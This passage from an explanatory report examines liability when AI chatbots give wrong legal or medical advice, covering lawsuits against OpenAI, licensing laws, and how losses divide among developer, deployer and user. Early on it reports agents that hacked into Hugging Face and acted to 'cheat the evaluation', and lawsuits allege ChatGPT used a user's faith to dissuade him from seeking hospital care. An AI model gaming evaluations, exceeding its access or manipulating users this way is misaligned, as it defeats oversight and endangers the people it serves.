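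The parties also disagree about whether software can have intent. Nippon Life cites legal scholars at Stanford who found that AI agents persist, adapt and plan in ways that the law usually treats as signs of intent in people. OpenAI answers that persistence is not enough and that intent depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon Life then pointed the court to OpenAI's own account of how its agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The account said that the agents were "hyperfocused" on a goal and that a model, knowing certain facts, acted to "cheat the evaluation".

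Engineers use such words as shorthand, and what agents did in an evaluation is weak evidence about a chat with a disappointed litigant. Still, the passage makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that words like "knowing" can never apply to its technology. This argument may matter less than the attention it has received suggests, because even if ChatGPT had something like knowledge, the court would need a reason to attribute it to OpenAI. Companies are normally held responsible for what their employees know, but ChatGPT is not an employee or, in law, a person.

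As of October 2026, the judge had not decided the motion to dismiss. A dismissal could rest on narrow grounds, such as the wording of the Attorney Act or the lack of facts about what OpenAI knew, so it would not necessarily mean that chatbots may give legal advice. If the judge lets the case continue, Nippon Life will still have to prove its allegations.

### Lawsuits over medical advice

Injured users have made similar accusations about medicine but have so far not proved them. In July 2026 Scott Winters, the pastor who survived blood clots in his lungs, accused OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and selling a defective product. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT gave him personalised and inaccurate medical advice in several hundred messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports his allegation that it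 also used his religious faith to talk him out of going to hospital. OpenAI has again answered that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

The family in the overdose suit of May 2026 complained of medical advice ten weeks before this case, although The Next Web describes this case as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. According to Bloomberg Law, the family alleges that on the day their son, Samuel Nelson, overdosed, ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested that he could add an antihistamine.

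Two more suits followed in the autumn. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a September suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treating his mental health problems. In October the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued in a California state court over her death. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

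Of these cases, the epilepsy suit seems closest to what medical licensing laws forbid. A leaflet may explain that doctors reduce such medicines gradually, but setting one patient's doses week by week is very much like prescribing and hard to describe as general information. Winters's case is less clear. Telling someone how urgent their symptoms are resembles a diagnosis, but telephone helplines and health websites do something similar by following fixed rules.

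Winning this argument would not be enough to win damages. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that a chiropractor's treatment had paralysed her, and the jury heard that he had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not in itself evidence of negligence. The licensing law was meant to protect patients from unskilled treatment, so she had to prove that his treatment had lacked skill and had injured her. New York's legislature later changed the rule in patients' favour, but the court's reasoning remains persuasive. Neither a chatbot's lack of a licence nor its high exam score shows whether its advice was right. The parents in the epilepsy case would still need evidence that the schedule was unsafe and that their daughter followed it.

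State governments have sued OpenAI on grounds that avoid the question of what counts as medicine. Florida sued in June 2026, relying partly on its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

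In a deception case, a court compares what a company told the public with what its product did. A state can bring such a case without waiting for an injured patient to sue. OpenAI's warnings would be part of its defence, so the result may depend on whether consumers paid more attention to those warnings or to how OpenAI promoted ChatGPT.

### Laws against posing as a professional

Some states have passed laws written for chatbots. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using titles or phrases, in advertising or in the system itself, that imply that a licensed health professional is providing the advice. The state's licensing boards can enforce it. Illinois went further for mental health in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless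 a licensed professional provides the therapy. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

In March 2026, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. The right to sue matters because licensing boards have limited staff and may not learn of a harmful conversation unless somebody complains.

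A ban on posing as a professional is easier to apply than a ban on giving professional advice, because an investigator can check whether an app calls one of its characters a psychiatrist. But a law that covers only false claims to a licence would not apply to a chatbot that says it is not a doctor and then tells a man with blood clots to stay in his chair. The claimants against OpenAI trusted the answers they received without needing to believe that a licensed person was writing to them. The experiments on labels suggest that knowing the source would have made little difference.

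### What OpenAI's usage policy forbids

OpenAI's usage policy forbids people to use ChatGPT for legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved, as ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports. Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI's terms did not ban tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, nine months after Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case.

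OpenAI can cite this policy as evidence that it told users not to rely on ChatGPT in this way. Nippon Life argues that the company knew what people were doing and was slow to forbid it. If Nippon Life is right about the earlier terms, OpenAI cannot use the ban as a defence for the motion to reopen or the filings Dela Torre made before October 2025.

The policy also puts the duty on the person seeking advice, whereas licensing law restrains the adviser to protect that person. A patient who asks ChatGPT about a swollen calf may be breaking the service's rules, even though ChatGPT answers the question. OpenAI has publicised how many people ask ChatGPT about healthcare, and it offers ChatGPT Health for such questions. A court may give little weight to a prohibition that the company seldom enforces and that its own products seem to contradict.

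### Protection, access and the profession's monopoly

People who want strict enforcement argue that laypeople cannot recognise bad advice. Jonah Perlin, a Georgetown law professor whom Pierga interviewed, says AI can produce legal text that looks convincing even when it is wrong. Licensed lawyers who make such mistakes can face malpractice claims and lose their licences. Mixon (2026), in *The practice nobody licensed*, asks who is responsible when AI practises law without a licence, and warns that if no one is, "we might be abolishing our profession".

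Bad legal advice also costs the other side money. If Nippon Life spent all of its $300,000 responding to Dela Torre's 87 later filings, each one cost the company about $3,400, while producing one with ChatGPT cost her almost nothing. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* predicts that other companies will face the same problem. Kalish cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people representing themselves, but such software makes mistakes, and a flagged filing is not necessarily frivolous.

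The argument for access to chatbots' legal help is that many people have no lawyer to consult. In 2025, people representing themselves, often because they could not afford a lawyer, brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts. Courts expect them to follow the same rules as lawyers. Perlin thinks that AI, on balance, gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. A chatbot's help is imperfect, but someone facing eviction alone would otherwise have none.

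Dela Torre is a poor example for this argument, because she had a lawyer who was right and she dismissed him. She is also a poor example of what usually happens. Disputes that end with a chatbot helping someone write a sensible letter, or persuading them not to sue, never reach a court, and nobody has counted them. A rule based on her case could take help away from a much larger group of people who never had a lawyer.

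Lawyers also have a financial interest in what counts as practising law. For much of the early nineteenth century, many American states let almost anyone practise. New Hampshire gave that right to every citizen over 21 in 1842, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter. Illinois passed its ban on corporations after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for transactional and clerical work. This history is a reason to examine the profession's arguments carefully, but it does not refute them. A rule can protect both lawyers' incomes and their clients, and the old freedom to practise does not show that clients were well served.

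Nippon Life wants an order that would bar OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. If practice included all advice on legal matters, ChatGPT might have to refuse to help a tenant answer a landlord. Lawyers have a much narrower monopoly in England and Wales, where the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including conducting litigation and appearing in court, and otherwise leaves people free to give legal advice without a licence. In England, Nippon Life's third claim would therefore have to concern the court papers rather than ChatGPT's opinion of the settlement.

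Regulators can also license a company that provides legal services through AI. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Regulated solicitors remain accountable for its work, and the regulator said the system would not propose case law, where the risk of fabrication is high. Clients therefore have someone to hold responsible, even though a lawyer does not have to write every letter. This arrangement is easier to make for one narrow service than for a general-purpose chatbot.

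American courts have tried giving self-represented people better tools. The Northern District of New York has a virtual assistant that guides them through its procedures, and Alaska's courts worked with a legal technology company on a chatbot. Alaska has also trained court staff to direct people who use AI towards reliable sources. These projects need money that courts often lack. A court's chatbot also has to stay neutral, so it cannot tell a litigant whether to accept a settlement.

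Kahana expects the Nippon Life case to push courts and regulators towards a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a developer could offer legal help without breaking licensing law. The conditions could address the failures in Dela Torre's case by requiring a chatbot, for instance, to verify every citation before including it in a court paper, and to recommend a second opinion from another lawyer before helping a user act against the first one's advice. Users would still get most of the help, but someone would need to test whether those who have already made up their minds heed the recommendation.

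## How a loss is divided among developer, deployer and user

More than one party can be at fault for the same wrong advice. Take the woman whose doctor accepted an AI tool's suggestion that her blood clot was a muscle strain. Suppose that the doctor never examined her leg, and that the developer knew the tool often missed clots after long flights but had not fixed it. Suppose also that the injury cost her £200,000 (an invented figure, like the other sums in her case). Some rules determine how much of this she can recover, while others only determine how the hospital and the developer divide the payment between them.

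### Several causes of one injury

The woman must prove causation by the "but for" test, and more than one breach can pass it. If a careful doctor would have ordered a scan whatever the tool suggested, her doctor's carelessness caused the injury. If her doctor would have ordered a scan on a better tool's advice, the developer's carelessness also caused it.

The but-for test fails when several breaches together cause an injury but no single one was necessary for it. Suppose a chatbot company, a local surgery and a hospital each carelessly delay a patient's treatment by 12 hours, and treatment works only if the total delay is under 20 hours. Removing any one breach would cut the delay from 36 hours to 24, which is still too long. Each defendant could truthfully say that the patient would have been injured anyway.

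English law deals with this through *material contribution to damage*. Mishcon de Reya explain that the rule applies when several parties, each in breach of duty, contributed to a single harm and no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself. The claimant then need only prove that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. Courts already use the rule in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

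In the Taskforce's example, as Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe it, two waste plants, one run by people and the other using AI, negligently release equal amounts of pollution into a river and together exceed a threshold. If neither release would have exceeded it alone, both were necessary, and the ordinary test would already be enough. The rule matters more when there is a third plant or a third delay.

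According to Mandagere, the rule covers only harm involving more than one wrongdoer. If the chatbot company and the surgery had been careful, the patient would have to show that the hospital's own 12-hour delay caused the harm, and on these figures it did not.

### When the user is partly to blame

*Contributory negligence* is a partial defence that reduces a claimant's damages when the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm. *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, quotes an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce in which an AI system suggests a driving route across soft, tidal sands. The driver knows of the hazard, crosses anyway and gets stuck. If the developer is liable for the cost of recovering the car, a court should reduce the damages. If recovery cost £1,000 and the driver were 40% responsible, the developer would pay £600.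 Pinsent Masons quote the Taskforce's view that the defence can never extinguish liability.

The driver is at fault because he knew about the sands. People who ask for medical or legal advice usually lack such knowledge. In the confidence experiments, readers were only slightly better than chance at spotting wrong answers, so a court that treated ordinary trust as carelessness would penalise people for failing at something most of them cannot do. The man with double vision is a harder case. He left his suspicion of a stroke out of his question, but only after a specialist had reassured him.

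Businesses are more likely to bear part of the loss themselves. A&O Shearman reports the Taskforce's examples of a commercial user who ignores the warnings supplied with a system or does not step in when errors first appear. A law firm that kept using a research tool after finding two invented cases in its output would probably recover less from the developer for a loss caused by a third.

Only the claimant's own fault counts for this purpose. The doctor's failure to examine the woman's leg does not reduce her £200,000.

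### Contribution, contracts and insurance

If the hospital and the developer are both liable for the same injury, the woman can normally recover the full £200,000 from either, though not twice. Whichever pays can then ask a court under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 to make the other contribute. If the hospital pays and the court finds the developer 40% responsible, the developer owes the hospital £80,000.

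The hospital bears the whole loss if the developer is bankrupt. The hospital also can recover nothing from the developer under the Act if the developer was careful and so was never liable to the woman. This matters most where the hospital owes a non-delegable duty and may have to pay without having been careless.

A contract can fill that gap or widen it. The developer might give a *warranty*, a promise that the tool meets a stated standard, or an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the hospital's losses from certain claims. It might also exclude or cap its liability. Companies that build applications on other companies' models can owe their customers more than they can recover from the model's developer, and A&O Shearman call them the "squeezed middle". For example, if the application developer has agreed to cover the hospital's full £200,000 loss, but its own contract with the foundation-model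 developer caps claims at £20,000, it has to pay the other £180,000 itself.

None of these terms binds the woman, because she did not agree to them.

| Rule or term | Effect on the injured woman | Effect between hospital and developer |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | Reduces her damages if she was at fault | They share a smaller bill |
| Contribution under the 1978 Act | None | Divides the bill by responsibility |
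| Indemnity in their contract | None | Moves the bill to whoever gave the indemnity |
| Cap or exclusion in their contract | None | Limits what one can recover from the other |
| Warning on the tool's screen | None, because she never saw it | Evidence that the hospital knew it had to check |
| Insurance | Makes it likelier that someone can pay | Depends on each party's policy |

A person who uses a chatbot directly, by contrast, usually has a contract with the developer in the form of the terms of use. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or personal injury that its negligence causes, but a disclaimer can limit claims for lost money if a court considers it fair.

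Some developers offer indemnities voluntarily. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) cites Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers who are sued for copyright infringement over material its AI produced. The paper suggests that such a promise can attract customers and also commit the developer to preventing the infringements it would have to pay for. An indemnity for wrong medical advice would work the same way, but would be much more expensive if one bad answer could leave a patient unable to earn a living.

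Insurance often determines whether an injured person who wins a case is paid. A policy's limits and exclusions can mean that payment depends on the defendant's own assets. A doctor whose policy excluded AI-assisted diagnosis might be liable for £200,000 and unable to pay it.

Compulsory insurance can also change the law of negligence. After legislators required vehicle owners to insure against injuring others, courts raised the standard of care for drivers, until even a learner had to drive as well as a competent motorist. If legislators required AI developers to carry insurance, courts might also become more willing to find them negligent.

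### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

Economists who study liability often recommend placing a loss on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 1% of the time and each error costs $20,000, so the expected loss is $200 per answer. A professional can check an answer for $60. If the check catches 65% of errors, it saves an average of $130 per answer, for a net gain of $70. If it catches only 35%, it saves $70, for a net gain of $10. The developer can instead spend $1 million on a fix that halves the error rate, which saves $10 million over 100,000 answers.

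The fix also makes checking less valuable, because it lowers the expected loss to $100 per answer. A check that catches 65% of errors now saves $65, which barely covers its cost. One that catches 35% saves $35, which is $25 less than it costs. The table gives the total cost of precautions and remaining errors over 100,000 answers.

| Precautions | Check catches 35% | Check catches 65% |
|---|---|---|
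| None | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Deployer checks every answer | $19.0 million | $13.0 million |
| Developer fixes the model | $11.0 million | $11.0 million |
| Both | $13.5 million | $10.5 million |

If the deployer's checks catch 35% of errors, the best rule makes the developer liable and does not expect the deployer to check every answer. If they catch 65%, it is slightly better for both to act, so the law should hold each responsible for its own precaution. On these figures, the developer's fix alone is best when checks catch less than 60% of errors, and both precautions are best between 60% and 90%. Above 90%, checking alone is best because the checks leave too few errors to justify the fix.

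The CORA physicians' catch rate of about a third is close to the lower figure, though doctors who can examine the patient might do better. The example assumes that checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one and that the deployer has to check every answer. If the system could accurately flag the riskiest tenth of its answers, checking only those would cost $600,000 instead of $6 million and could be worthwhile even after the fix.

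The hospital and the developer could reach the cheapest arrangement by contract, however the law first assigns the loss. The patient is not part of that negotiation, and a layperson who asks a chatbot directly cannot negotiate with its developer.

### An economic model of undetected fabrications

De Chiara and colleagues analyse the same choice mathematically. In their economic model, a firm sells an AI system to an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who chooses between a safe course and a risky one. The safe course earns the expert nothing and harms nobody. The risky course earns the expert V, but with probability q conditions are bad and it causes harm H to a client, where H is greater than V. The expert then also suffers a reputational loss d. The client makes no decisions.

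The AI recommends one of the two courses. With probability ρ its information is sound and the recommendation is correct. Otherwise it has fabricated something, and the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The AI is therefore right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/2 = (1 + ρ)/2

The firm can spend money to raise ρ above a publicly known baseline, but nobody outside the firm can see whether it has done so. The expert can pay k for a check that exposes a fabrication with probability m.

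An expert who is liable bears the full cost of the harm and so has the right incentives to check and to choose between the two courses. But the firm spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot see an improvement and will not pay extra for it.

If the firm is liable, it has a reason to invest in accuracy. When the expert follows a favourable recommendation without checking, a fabrication causes harm only if it favours the risky course, which happens half the time, and conditions turn out to be bad. If the system fabricates with probability 1 − ρ and conditions are bad with probability q, the probability of harm is q(1 − ρ)/2. If q is 30% and the loss H is $20,000, raising ρ by one percentage point saves the firm $30 per decision on average (0.01 × 0.3 × $20,000 / 2). If the expert checks and catches 65% of fabrications, the saving falls to $10.50. Better checking can therefore lead the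 firm to build a less accurate system, sometimes less accurate than would be best overall.

Making the firm liable can also distort the expert's behaviour. An expert with little reputation to lose follows every favourable recommendation without checking it, because the firm will pay for any harm. An expert with more to lose may avoid a useful system because they expect that they would not bother to check it and that their reputation would suffer if it was wrong.

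De Chiara and colleagues conclude that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checks, which requires a baseline accuracy that is neither very low nor very high. Once the baseline is high enough, making the firm liable is always better, because checking is no longer worthwhile but the firm still has a reason to improve the system. The best rule may therefore change as AI improves.

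They also consider a compromise in which the firm is liable if the expert checked, and the expert is liable otherwise. Experts then check more, but some of that checking only shifts liability to the firm. A court would also need proof that the expert checked, and sometimes proof of what the expert found.

The results come from an economic model rather than data, and the model makes several simplifying assumptions. There is only one firm, and both it and the expert can always pay what they owe. Liability is the firm's only reason to invest in unseen accuracy, whereas real developers also compete and have reputations to protect. The model also assumes that checking never leads the expert to reject correct information. The CORA physicians sometimes did reject right answers, so the model probably overstates the value of checking.

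The assumption that not everyone can see how accurate the system is matters especially for policy. If everyone could, making the expert liable would give both parties the right incentives, because the firm could charge more for a better system. Reliable public error rates could therefore partly replace developer liability.

This account concerns an expert who advises someone else, so it does not directly describe a patient who asks a chatbot about her own symptoms. De Chiara and colleagues note that when the decision-maker bears all the harm, having no liability rule has the same effect as making the decision-maker liable. By their reasoning, a developer that is not liable to such users has no reason to invest in accuracy that those users cannot see.

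### Whom the legislative proposals would burden

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have helped claimants against both developers and deployers. Its main presumption was about causation. Once a claimant had proved certain kinds of fault, a court could presume that the fault had led to the AI's output. De Chiara and colleagues instead describe the proposal as a presumption of fault for operators over a broad range of damage. Where national law allowed a claim for financial loss, the proposal might have helped the tenant or the saver whom the revised product directive leaves out.

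Since the Commission withdrew the proposal, claimants have had to prove fault under each country's ordinary rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

The US RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would leave more of the loss with professionals. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes a safe harbour from lawsuits for developers that disclose their training data and evaluation methods. Doctors, lawyers and other "learned professionals" would remain subject to the usual malpractice standards. The bill was to take effect on 1 December 2025, but Congress had not passed it by then.

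The economic model partly supports the RISE Act, since professional liability works well when buyers can see how accurate a system is. But a doctor could not learn from a list of training data and evaluation methods how often a tool misses blood clots in patients like hers. A safe harbour would be easier to defend if developers had to disclose error rates on real cases to qualify for it.

More recent American proposals would put the burden on developers. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

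The words "third parties" could limit how much these proposals help people who receive bad advice. A patient whose doctor used a model may well be a third party, but someone who asks a chatbot directly is its user. A wrong answer also might not count as an "action" under the SAFE AI Act, since that word describes an AI agent breaking into a computer system better than it describes a chatbot giving a wrong answer about a symptom.

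The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, proposes strict liability for developers of the most advanced models in its *Strict liability model bill one pager* (2026). Injured people could sue for up to six years after discovering their injury. The bill would ban liability waivers and forced arbitration. It would also void any contract that forces others to indemnify these developers, so a developer with strong bargaining power could not pass the loss to a hospital or a small application company.

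### Who should bear more of the loss

The best argument for putting more of the loss on developers is that a fix they make reaches every user. If a thousand hospitals each check for the same mistake, they repeat the same work, and some will still miss it. Developers also have the test results and can spread the cost over millions of customers. However, a foundation-model developer may know nothing about how a hospital uses its model, and the hospital may have less reason to be careful if the developer always pays.

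Deployers know the setting in which a tool is used. A hospital, for example, can let a tool summarise notes but not rule out blood clots, and can give doctors time to check its output. It is reasonable to hold the hospital liable for those decisions, but harder to justify holding it liable for every error the tool makes, because its staff may catch only a minority of them and its contract may prevent it from recovering the cost.

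Users can sometimes prevent harm very easily, as the driver could have by taking another road. A patient could also easily add a missing symptom to her question, but she may not know that it matters, so a general warning is a poor reason to leave the loss with her. There is a stronger reason to do so when the system asked about the symptom and she gave a false answer.

If all of these parties were careful, the user may still bear the loss. In its response to the Taskforce's draft, APIL, an association of personal injury lawyers, feared that injured people could also go without redress if courts held that an AI system broke the chain of causation by learning new principles.

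Strict liability would give more of these people a claim, but it could also lead developers to withhold useful advice. Suppose each answer benefits its reader by $300 on average and carries an expected loss of $200. The answer is worth providing overall, but a developer that earns a few cents per answer and pays for every error would do better to refuse the question. It could instead charge $200 to cover the expected loss, but the people with no doctor or lawyer to ask are often the least able to pay.

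A negligence rule reduces that danger, because a developer that has made the $1 million fix owes nothing for the errors that remain. Those errors still cost $100 per answer, and the people who receive the wrong answers bear that loss. Strict liability is easier to justify for tools that hospitals and law firms buy, because the price can include the cost of compensation. For free general-purpose chatbots, lawmakers have to choose between leaving some injured users uncompensated and accepting that the chatbots will answer fewer questions, unless insurance or public money covers part of the loss.
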